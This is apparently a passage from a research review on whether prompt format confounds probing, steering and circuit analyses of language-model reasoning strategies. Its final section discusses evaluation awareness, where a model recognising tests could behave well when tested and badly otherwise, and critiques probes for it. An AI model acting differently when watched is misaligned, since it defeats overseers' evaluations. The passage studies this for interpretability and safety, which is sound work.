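| Labels shuffled among | Probe accuracy on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| All problems | 50% |
| Problems in the same test set | 65% |
| Problems with the same function and test set | 76% |

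A probe therefore has to beat 76%, not 50%, to show that the state contains more information about strategy than can be predicted from the function and test set. For the version of the model that often gave up derivation, the probe beat its baseline before the model had written any reasoning (p < 0.001). Comparing the probe with this baseline accounts for the kind of problem without altering the hidden states.

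A strategy probe also needs to be compared with a baseline that guesses from format alone. In the invented example, with equally many prompts of each type, guessing "elimination" when a prompt has options and "derivation" otherwise is right 84% of the time. A probe that scores 84% could be detecting only the options. If it scores higher, the state also contains information about strategy that format doesn't supply. Where format completely determines strategy, no probe can beat the baseline, and only an intervention can distinguish a state that represents strategy from one that records the format.

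Labels from reasoning traces also have a weakness, because the written reasoning may only justify a decision the model has already made, not show how the model reached it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies tool-use decisions that the hidden states already encode before any visible reasoning.

### Hidden states that drive behaviour

Claim D shows that subtracting format is not always overadjustment when format affects strategy, although the total effect of reasoning type and the search for strategy states both suggest that it is.

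Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when a prompt has options and 0 when it doesn't, and no later computation uses it. The options influence the response through other tokens. The model from the example then uses elimination on 80% of prompts where the number is 1 and on 10% where it is 0. Changing the number would have no effect, even though the 70-point gap looks like strong evidence that it drives elimination. Format causes the strategy here and also confounds the relation between the state and the strategy. Comparing only prompts with the same format avoids the error, but in this extreme case the number never varies within a format, so the comparison couldn't detect a real effect either.

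Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusals. If a layer's hidden states predict whether a model will refuse a request, an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both those states and the refusal. Holding format fixed controls for one such common cause, but subject and difficulty can be others. Changing the hidden state while keeping the prompt the same controls for everything in the prompt.

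*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used such an intervention. The study compared prompts that asked directly for an answer with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, an instruction that is part of the template. To find features that responded to this instruction, it used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. It then kept the direct prompt and raised one or a few of these features at the first step of the response.

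| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, features raised | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |

These are accuracies on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The wording of the prompt didn't change, so it can't explain the gains. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote longer responses, averaging 83 tokens instead of 17. Neither raising the features nor giving the step-by-step instruction helped this model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Suppressing the features lowered accuracy even with the instruction present, which suggests that the instruction normally works partly through them.

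In this study, the researchers had to let format vary before they could hold it fixed. They found candidate features by comparing each feature's average activation between the two kinds of prompt. Subtracting each kind's average would have made all the differences zero and left no candidates to test.

### Holding format fixed or erasing it

Holding format fixed means comparing examples that share a format. Erasing it means altering the hidden states so that format no longer shows. For some purposes the two are equivalent. Let F be format, and let E be everything else that affects one number h in the hidden state, with F and E independent and each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose

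h = F + E

behaviour = h + F

so that raising h by 1 raises the behaviour score by 1. A regression of behaviour on h alone gives a coefficient of 1.5 because of omitted-variable bias, and adding F as a control variable gives the correct value, 1. Regressing behaviour on the residual h − F also gives 1. According to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the two methods always agree on this coefficient in ordinary linear regression. Residualization is therefore a legitimate way to hold format fixed when the question is how strongly h affects behaviour.

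The mistake comes from treating how well the residual predicts behaviour as a measure of how much the state matters. Behaviour equals 2F + E and has a variance of 5, of which the residual E accounts for a fifth. But E accounts for half of h's variance. The other half is the mediated part, which affects behaviour through h just as strongly per unit but is missing from the residual. Pfeuffer and colleagues note that researchers may want to remove this part, for instance in work on fairness.

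Average differences between prompts can affect what a model does. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and looked for a rule that converts the hidden states under one prompt into those under the other. The simplest rule adds the difference between the two average states to every state. Residualizing on the prompt would delete exactly this difference. When they ran a model on one prompt and added this difference to the state at a single layer, its answers agreed better with those expected under the other prompt. Rules that also mixed the numbers in the state came closer. This is only indirect evidence about format, since the paired prompts asked different questions instead of presenting the same question differently.

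What can safely be removed also depends on the effect being estimated. Researchers often compress medical records into a short vector and adjust for that. In *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, Cao (2026) proves that a vector good enough for comparing two treatments can fail when the aim is to estimate how much of an effect passes through a mediator.

One of Cao's formulas gives a simple example. A researcher assigns a treatment A at random, and compression has lost a patient characteristic R. Suppose

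M = A + R + noise

Y = A + R + noise

with R and both noise terms independent and each of variance 1. The mediator M has no effect on Y. Comparing treated with untreated patients gives the correct total effect of 1, even without R. But a regression of Y on A and M gives M a coefficient of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, because R affects both M and Y. Half the effect appears to pass through M, although none does.

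In a language-model study, A could be the random addition of answer options, M a number in the hidden state, Y a measure of strategy and R the difficulty of the task. A researcher could safely leave out difficulty when estimating the total effect of adding options, but leaving it out could badly mislead them about whether that effect passes through the hidden state.

Cao adds that the definition of some indirect effects depends on which variables a researcher adjusts for, so changing the representation can change the quantity being estimated as well as the estimate. In one simulation with 3,000 patients, the vector representing each patient's records had lost a rare confounder, and confidence intervals for the indirect effect contained the true value only 2% of the time. Measuring how accurately the vector could reproduce the records did not expose the problem. Similarly, if a format probe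 scores at chance after erasure, linear traces of format are gone, but the remaining states may still be inadequate for the claim.

### The regression on Qwen3-14B

Sahoo and colleagues subtracted what they could predict from source, option count and response length. Each has a different place in the diagram.

Source is a cause of reasoning type, format and content, so adjusting for it would block the back-door paths from reasoning type to the hidden state if any source contained more than one reasoning type. Source also combines content with format, and the regression captures some real differences in format only through source. For example, the template has separate fields for context and question, but shows only the question for ARC tasks in which the two overlap. A researcher who wants to adjust for format has to record such features separately from the benchmark's name.

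Option count is a suitable variable for testing whether reasoning type is decodable beyond format, but it doesn't help in this dataset because LogiQA and ARC questions have the same number of options and αNLI questions have a different number.

Response length comes after the hidden state and may be one of its effects. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trains probes to predict features of a response, including its length, from hidden states computed before the model generates any text. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) reports that such probes can also predict other features, including the number of reasoning steps and the model's confidence. *LARFT* (2026) finds that hidden states at the first generated token are linked to final length, mainly from around layer 10, and interprets this as a sign that the model has already settled on an overall strategy.

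Subtracting response length can therefore remove a strategy signal that has nothing to do with format. Suppose one number in the state is 1 before derivation and −1 before elimination, and the two strategies are equally common. Responses average 260 tokens for derivation and 140 for elimination, with a standard deviation of 60 within each group. The regression then predicts

number = (length − 200) / 120

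The average prediction is 0.5 for derivation and −0.5 for elimination, so subtracting the predictions halves the gap between the strategies. This would happen even if every prompt had the same format. None of the four claims requires adjusting for response length. Prompt length is different because it is a feature of format and comes before the state.

The clusters and other geometric measurements have a further problem, because the researchers calculated them only from correctly answered tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) models reasoning in two stages:

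P(strategy, answer | prompt) = P(strategy | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, strategy)

Correctness then depends on both the prompt and the strategy, which makes it a collider. Suppose the model derives on half the tasks and eliminates on the other half, in LogiQA and ARC alike. On LogiQA, derivation succeeds 92.4% of the time and elimination 54%. On ARC, both succeed 93.6% of the time. These invented rates reproduce the overall accuracies of 73.2% and 93.6% in the study. Among correct answers, the share that used derivation is

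- LogiQA: 92.4 / (92.4 + 54) = 63%
- ARC: 93.6 / (93.6 + 93.6) = 50%

Keeping only correct answers has created a 13-point difference in strategy between two benchmarks on which the model behaves identically. The difference arose because the ratio of derivation's accuracy to elimination's was not the same on both benchmarks. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* avoids this risk by labelling both correct and incorrect responses.

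The filter removed 67 LogiQA tasks, 16 from ARC and 22 from αNLI. These removals are unlikely to have produced three almost perfectly separate clusters, but they could distort finer comparisons. For instance, Sahoo and colleagues estimate that the deductive states vary along about 21 dimensions, the inductive ones along 29 and the abductive ones along 34. Some of that difference could come from removing more than a quarter of the LogiQA tasks.

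Their steering experiment was better designed to test whether a hidden state drives behaviour, because it changed the state without changing the prompt. But the direction they added was the difference between two benchmarks' averages, so it mixed subject, format and anything related to reasoning. He, Xiong and colleagues found that directions built from average differences worked worse than individual features in every model they tested, and sometimes failed entirely. This is another reason to give little weight to the null result.

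### Does a strategy count if format triggered it?

Suppose a model weighs competing hypotheses only because the prompt lists them. One could object that this isn't real abductive reasoning, since the model never recognised that the task called for an explanation. The objection is correct about recognition. Anyone who claims that the model recognises abductive tasks has to show that it responds differently to them than to other tasks in the same format.

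But how a process starts doesn't determine what kind of process it is. A model is using an abductive strategy if it compares each hypothesis with the observations and rejects the one that fits worse, whatever prompted it to do so, but not if it just picks the more familiar sentence, even if the task is abductive. Researchers have to examine the process to find out which of these the model is doing, and subtracting format from the hidden states doesn't help with that.

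The objection is stronger as a warning about reliability, because a strategy that depends on a list of options may disappear when the list is removed. But strategies can also fail to carry over for other reasons. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, the task format stayed the same, yet one version of the model used derivation on only 48% of problems where the answer differed in length from the given output. Another version, also trained on problems with a single solution, used it on 92%. Testing a strategy under new conditions is therefore worthwhile whatever triggers it.

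### Can a deterministic network have causes?

Another objection is that words like "cause" and "confounder" don't apply when nothing is random. The prompt fixes every hidden state, and because Sahoo and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable next token, it fixed the whole response too. On this view, the states only pass on what the prompt has already determined.

Causal models don't need randomness inside the system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables with a mechanism for each, which computes its value from the values of the variables. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) applies the idea to transformers by treating the graph of a network's computations as its causal graph. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as

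H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden states and Y is the output. An intervention replaces one of these equations, for example by setting H₂ to a chosen value, and the remaining equations determine what follows. Randomness enters only when the researcher samples inputs and interventions.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that evaluates a logical formula and answers "true" if its output is above zero. For one input, its first hidden value is −0.34 and its output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". Setting that hidden value to 1.34 without changing the input raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true". The hidden value therefore affects the answer, even though the input normally determines both.

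Determinism limits what researchers can learn without intervening. Each prompt produces only one hidden state, so adjusting for the entire prompt leaves no variation to study. Adjusting for format alone leaves variation between prompts, but subject and difficulty also vary between them and may confound the comparison. Only an intervention can give the state a second value for the same prompt.

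## Does format change how language models reason?

The arrow from format to strategy in these diagrams assumes that format can change how a model reasons. To test this, researchers have to change how a task is presented without changing the task itself, then check whether the model solves it differently. Experiments that come close to this show that format affects how much a model writes, how it uses answer options and, in small models, which internal mechanism produces the answer. There is much less evidence that format makes a model switch between deduction, induction and abduction.

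### Format in training

The largest measured effects come from training. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to turn free-form maths problems into multiple-choice questions. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100,000 problems, one copy on each version. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is correct. For comparison, they also trained on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, which changed the subject but kept the format.

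To describe strategies, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to read models' responses and propose pairs of contrasting approaches. They used clustering to reduce the 4,057 proposals to six pairs, such as top-down or bottom-up, and inductive or deductive. GPT-4o then assigned each response to one side of every pair. They measured the differences between models with Cohen's d, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Changing the training format produced differences of up to 1.5, while changing the subject always produced less than 0.2. On a set of competition maths problems, for example, nearly 85% of responses from the model trained on multiple choice were bottom-up, compared with about 15% from the model trained on free-form answers.

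The two models also wrote differently. On Arena-Hard, a test of how well models follow users' requests, the free-form model used the word "wait" 8.76 times per answer, while the multiple-choice model used it 1.89 times. Lee and colleagues say the multiple-choice model considers several approaches early on, while the free-form model follows one approach and checks it repeatedly.

The strategy labels depend on GPT-4o's judgement, unlike the word counts. Human annotators found the results of each labelling stage reasonable in 92% to 97% of cases, but they were rating GPT-4o's finished work, and a label can look reasonable without being the one an independent reader would choose. The reward may also explain part of the effect. A random guess among five options earns the reward one time in five, while a random free-form answer almost never does, so a model trained on free-form problems has more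 to gain from checking its work. This is still an effect of format, but it comes from the incentives in training and might not appear when the same model is prompted in two formats.

This result has limited bearing on probing, because a researcher who probes one model works with fixed weights, so the training format is the same for every prompt and can't confound or mediate anything. Lee and colleagues show that training format helps determine which strategies a model acquires. Whether the format of a prompt then affects which of those strategies the model uses can't be determined from their other data. They found that models tend to use similar strategies on similar questions, but two of the three benchmarks behind that finding were multiple-choice and the third was open-ended, so similar questions were also likely to share a format and a source.

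### Format in the prompt

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how the same models answered yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions with their thinking modes switched off. They measured how often the visible response still contained reasoning. Another language model, GPT-5.5, judged the responses without knowing which model had written them, and it agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. Explicit reasoning was least common on yes-or-no questions, more common on multiple choice and most common on open questions, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned in 99.9% of its responses. Differences between benchmarks could explain part of this pattern, but Lei and colleagues also rewrote the same questions in different formats, and models were much more likely to give only an answer when the prompt listed candidate answers.

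This is the closest available test to the experiment on Qwen3-14B, because it includes a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and also switches thinking off. However, it measures only whether a model reasons, not how. The judge's category for explicit reasoning covers deduction, calculation, comparison and elimination. A model that calculated the answer to an open question and eliminated options on a multiple-choice question would count as reasoning both times, so we can infer little about strategy from a difference in how often models reason. Rewriting a question as yes-or-no also changes part of the task, because checking a proposed answer is different from finding one.

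Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied how the type of question affects the quality of language models' reasoning. They gave five models 300 school maths problems and 300 deductive problems, each in short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false versions. The deductive problems were short stories containing three facts from which the answer follows and two irrelevant facts. Human evaluators counted the reasoning in a response as correct only if every step was right.

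On the maths problems, 12 of 15 comparisons between short answers and multiple choice showed no significant difference in reasoning accuracy. On the deductive problems, 10 of 15 showed a significant difference, with reasoning more accurate for short answers in seven and for multiple choice in three. The table gives the share of deductive problems with fully correct reasoning for three of the models.

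| Model | Short answer | Five options | Five options, always "Something else" | True or false, always true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 74.3% | 41.8% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7% | 66.3% | 48.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 36.3% | 38.0% | 0.7% | 30.7% |

In the second column of figures, the correct answer appeared equally often in each of the five positions. In the third, it was always the last option, "Something else". Answer options improved Llama's reasoning but worsened GPT-4o's, so no single explanation of their effect fits both models.

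Song and colleagues also saw behaviour specific to particular question formats. On true-or-false questions, models tended to choose an answer before solving the problem. On multiple-choice questions where "Something else" was correct, some models finished a valid calculation and then kept repeating it, trying to reach one of the listed numbers. These are changes in how a model approaches a task, so they are better evidence that format affects reasoning than the accuracy figures are. A model can use the same method and still score higher with options, because the list can alert it to an arithmetic mistake. The tests date from late 2024, and today's models are far stronger.

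Answer options also affect models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they reasoned from the question alone, and the difference was larger still for reasoning models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares formal problems with theory-of-mind tasks, which test reasoning about what other people believe or want. Options often helped on formal problems, where they narrow the possibilities and let the model check its result, but often hurt on theory-of-mind tasks. The study suggests that on those tasks models match the wording of the options to the story instead of working out what a character believes.

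If the effect of format depends on the kind of task, subtracting each format's average will not remove all of it. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when a formal problem comes with answer options, -1 when a theory-of-mind problem does, and 0 when there are no options. With equally many problems of each kind, the number averages 0 in both formats. Subtracting each format's average then changes nothing, and the effect of format stays in the data. A researcher who adjusted for format this way would wrongly believe the effect was gone.

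Format can also affect how often a model abandons a correct answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tested models on questions about images and diagrams, and measured how often they reached the correct answer and then reasoned their way out of it. The rate was 0.11 for multiple choice and substantially higher for free-form questions. If models were wavering at random, they should hit the correct answer by chance and then leave it at least as often with a short list of options as with free-form answers. The paper therefore attributes the difference to the lack of a fixed set of answers to constrain the reasoning.

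An experiment in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) comes close to showing a switch between types of reasoning. It gave models sentences such as "Some teenagers criticize Guy" and a second statement, "Not all teenagers criticize Guy." The second statement doesn't follow logically, because the first is true even if all teenagers criticize Guy. People usually infer it anyway, because they assume a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. When models had to choose whether the second statement follows, may be true or false, or must be false, they drew this everyday inference in at most 9% of cases. A yes-or-no format restricted this inference less.

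But the question also changed with the format. In the yes-or-no version, the model had to say whether to conclude that the speaker believes the second statement, while in the three-way version it had to identify the logical relation between the sentences. A model that read both prompts carefully should answer them differently. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to the question, as expected, but doesn't show whether the layout had any effect of its own.

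*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tests whether models solve maths problems differently when they have to fill in a template in JSON or XML, two standard data formats. Such a prompt is long because it has to describe every field. The JSON prompt has 1,774 characters, compared with 82 for a plain request to think step by step, so an effect of the extra instructions could easily be mistaken for an effect of the template. To separate the two, the study adds a 1,280-character prompt that asks for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Comparing the JSON prompt with the prose prompt isolates the effect of the template, and comparing the prose prompt with the short one isolates the effect of the extra instructions.

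### Different formats and different mechanisms

A model's written reasoning doesn't fully show what happens inside it, so some researchers look for a *circuit*, the set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Many of these components are attention heads. Each attention step has several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information between tokens in its own way.

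Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt in a single task. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". Franco and colleagues varied the order of the two names at the start and used 15 wordings. They then grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared.

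In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they split into smaller groups that followed the wording. One head in GPT-2 Small that copies the right name to the end of the sentence was active in both groups but received different information in each. When Mary's name came second, the head used a signal marking her name as the second item in a pair. That signal was useless when her name came first, and the head instead used more general cues about parallel structure.

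This is direct evidence that the form of a prompt can change how a model solves a task. Accuracy would not have revealed the change, because Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model got right. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M are also very small by current standards, and completing a sentence with a name is very different from solving a logic problem.

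In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote several variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested whether it also worked on the others. They measured this by faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone preserves the model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it preserves none of it.

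| Task | Pairs of variants | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits carried over in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs, or 32%. This is limited evidence that presentation changes the mechanism, because three quarters of the pairs come from the task about boxes and many variants differ in more than format. Some have more people or longer sums, and some ask about a different item in a list. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. The 86 pairs whose circuits carried over in only one direction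 are also ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are clear evidence of different mechanisms.

Another experiment by Rai and colleagues bears on the claim that Qwen3-14B reasons uniformly. They mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that handled both. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The search had merged two mechanisms, since a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. A description that fits pooled data well is therefore weak evidence that the model handles every task in the pool the same way.

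### Shared parts with different inputs

Some parts of a model work in much the same way across prompt styles. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that state a task ("The antonym of push is") with prompts that show examples of it. They found attention heads whose output, when translated into words, names the task, with words such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two styles shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks.

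Yang and colleagues then used patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They copied these heads' average output into prompts that gave no hint of the task, and the model often went on to perform it. The effect was similar whichever style the output came from. Accuracy on the same antonyms could still differ fourfold between prompts. The heads were more active in prompts that the model got right, and increasing their activity corrected some of the failures. On this account, the wording of a prompt changes how strongly the same mechanism is activated.

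The 73% figure depends on a lenient definition. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its top ten words matches a list of words for the task. The heads also account for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other parts of the model may work differently.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms or cause and effect, in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. For each prompt, they added up the outputs of the few attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answer. Earlier researchers had called this sum a function vector and often treated it as the model's representation of the task. For the same relation, the vectors from the two formats were nearly perpendicular. Vectors for different relations in the same type of format were nearly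 identical, with an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose output depended on the relation and not on the format. They found some, but these were almost entirely different heads. Among the top ten of each kind, at most one head appeared in both lists in any model. To compare their effects, the researchers added each type of vector to a Llama prompt that ended with "salty" and mixed examples of antonyms with French translations:

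| Vector for "antonym" | Taken from open-ended prompts | Taken from multiple-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From the heads with the largest causal effect | "sweet" rises by 56 points | An opening bracket rises by 53 points |
| From the heads that ignore format | "sweet" rises by 49 points | "sweet" rises by 35 points |

The bracket appears because the multiple-choice prompts put brackets around their option letters. The model therefore has a representation of "antonym" that doesn't depend on format, but the heads that matter most for its answers combine the relation with the format. If the function vectors in one format are equally long, a similarity of 0.90 means their average accounts for about nine tenths of each vector's squared length. Subtracting that average would discard most of what these heads contribute, including whatever gets the model to reply in the right form.

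These results conflict less than they appear to, because a model can reuse its components and still work differently. Opiełka and colleagues copied values from one format to the other and found that the same heads had the largest causal effect, even though the heads' outputs differed between formats. The name-copying head in GPT-2 was active for both name orders but used different cues. Counting shared heads therefore can't settle whether format changes a model's strategy. It is more useful to distinguish changes in how strongly a mechanism runs, which Yang and colleagues found, from changes in which information it uses, which Franco and colleagues found. Only a change in the information looks like a different way of solving the task.

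### Encoding a format without acting on it

A model's hidden states can encode a format that has no effect on its behaviour. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, gave four small coding models programming problems with and without the comment "Think step by step". In every model, probes could tell the two prompts apart with over 90% accuracy by the fourth layer. This is unsurprising, since the prompts contain different words.

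The comment's effect on behaviour varied far more. It raised the share of problems solved by the basic version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B by 13.4 percentage points and lowered it by 15.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions. It made no significant difference to either version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and the instruction-trained version's answers grew by only two tokens on average. The probes were about equally accurate in all these cases, so their accuracy did not predict whether the comment would help, hurt or do nothing. The harm seen in the small instruction-trained Qwen model was absent from the 7-billion-parameter version.

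Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, distinguished between a model encoding an instruction and the instruction changing the model's processing more widely. They studied system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, in 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, they compared the hidden states with and without an instruction, using a score that is 1 when the pattern of similarities among the tokens stays the same, and counted the layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95. A probe could identify the category of instruction at every layer, but the share of layers that changed varied by category. In the 14 smaller models, it averaged 44.5% for instructions about the format of the answer, 7.3% for instructions about safety and 4.9% for minimal instructions.

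As a check, Usama and Chang replaced the hidden states at the most changed layers with those from a run without the instruction. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the amount of code in the response more than the same replacement at the least changed layers did. The changes that format instructions make to hidden states therefore affect the response. But the instructions told the model how to lay out its answer, and producing a different layout requires different hidden states, so the result doesn't show that the model reached its answer in a different way.

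### The line that gives the answer

Format can strongly affect a model's answers and still mislead researchers about its reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examined a common way to find out which steps of a written solution matter. Researchers insert errors into some steps, give the solution back to a model, and measure how far its accuracy falls. A large fall seems to show that the model's computation depends on those steps.

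Solutions to the GSM8K maths problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia inserted errors into the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points, from 97% to 21%. Errors in the first or middle third made almost no difference. When Garcia removed only the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by just 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

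A second experiment paired correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong answer line, using 300 problems for each combination. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia emphasises how little the reasoning matters. When the final answer line is correct, the reasoning changes accuracy by only 5 points. But when that line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy from 2% to 40%. The model does use the reasoning steps, but the answer line usually overrides them.

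The position of the line matters as well as its content. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when the same answer appeared in a header before the question. Position is a feature of format in the strict sense, so format clearly affects the model's behaviour here.

A model's sensitivity to late errors in a finished solution doesn't show where the computation takes place. Garcia also had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions and stopped it after each step to ask for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% when allowed to finish. The model therefore worked towards the answer gradually as it wrote, and its sensitivity to late errors came mostly from reading the answer off the last line.

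Whether to remove the answer line depends on the claim being tested. A study of which steps contribute to the computation should remove it, because it makes the last steps look more important than they are. But the line is the main cause of the model's answer, so a study of what determines that answer should keep it. Removing the line can also create new problems. For example, when Garcia replaced it with "Let me verify this computation" in one version, 94 of Qwen 2.5-7B's 100 answers had the wrong sign.

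The effect weakens in larger models. Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only 1% of the time, so the most capable current models may be largely unaffected. Qwen3-14B, the model used in the experiment on reasoning types, still followed it in 48% of cases.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Song and colleagues provide the best evidence that prompt format matters for deduction. They found differences in the correctness of the reasoning on most of their comparisons. But their problems were deductive in every format, and their results don't show that the models replaced deduction with induction or abduction. Lee and colleagues labelled responses as inductive or deductive, and training format affected all six of their pairs more than subject did. But GPT-4o assigned those labels, which didn't include abduction, and the study measured the effects of training format rather than prompt format.

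The evidence on induction comes from a very simple form of it, in which the model infers a rule from cases. For example, a prompt gives "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then asks about "clean". Opiełka and colleagues used such examples in both of their formats, which held the type of reasoning fixed, and found that the most influential heads worked differently. Yang and colleagues compared instructions that state the rule with examples that leave the model to infer it, so changing the style of prompt also changed the type of reasoning. The heads that the two styles share may carry out a task once the model has identified it, and the induction may happen elsewhere.

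There is hardly any direct evidence on whether format changes abductive reasoning. Inferring someone's beliefs from their actions can require finding the best explanation, so the finding that answer options hurt performance on theory-of-mind tasks may be relevant. But many of these tasks only require keeping track of who saw what, which is closer to deduction. None of these experiments compares a model's strategy on a clearly abductive task, such as choosing between two explanations in αNLI, with and without the explanations in the prompt.

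The experiment on Qwen3-14B also compared two options with four, a format contrast that these studies barely examine. Most of them compare prompts with options to prompts without, or rearrange a sentence. Song and colleagues found that accuracy could change between five options and eleven, but they cite earlier work that found no significant difference between two, three and four. A model quite plausibly compares two hypotheses directly and works through four options by elimination, but nobody seems to have shown this yet.

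## When has controlling for format corrected a finding, and when has it damaged one?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used for real. A model that recognises tests could behave well during them and badly elsewhere. Controlling for format clearly corrected a finding about this ability, but the meaning of the corrected finding is less clear.

### A probe for tests that detected layout

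*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from real-use prompts. The probes also worked on real-world prompts outside their training data, which the paper presented as evidence that the model represents the distinction internally. But test prompts, unlike most users' messages, usually follow a fixed template, often with lettered options.

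Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by collecting prompts of all four kinds:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual | ShareGPT messages |

ShareGPT is a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and MuTual is a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the messages, for instance by turning a user's request into a four-option question.

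Devbunova trained one probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions and unaltered ShareGPT messages of similar length, and a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
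|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified messages by format whenever format and label disagreed. Tone made no difference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the messages in formal academic prose but kept their structure, the probe still classified almost all of them as real use.

This corrects the finding, because a detector of layout alone would do just as well on the standard contrast. Devbunova changed the data and subtracted nothing from the hidden states. The experiment used a newly trained probe and a much smaller model than the 2025 study did, so it doesn't prove that the earlier probes worked the same way. But it removes the main reason for trusting them.

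### What the second probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on crossed data learned the concept of being tested, but the data also fit a simpler explanation, that it learned to recognise prompts from ShareGPT. Every real-use prompt, rewritten or not, comes from ShareGPT, and no test prompt does. Devbunova crossed format with the label but left source tied to the label, and tested the probe on a random fifth of the same data. The probe could therefore score well by using any feature that identifies ShareGPT prompts, such as the things people ask a chatbot about or phrasing typical of DeepSeek-V3.

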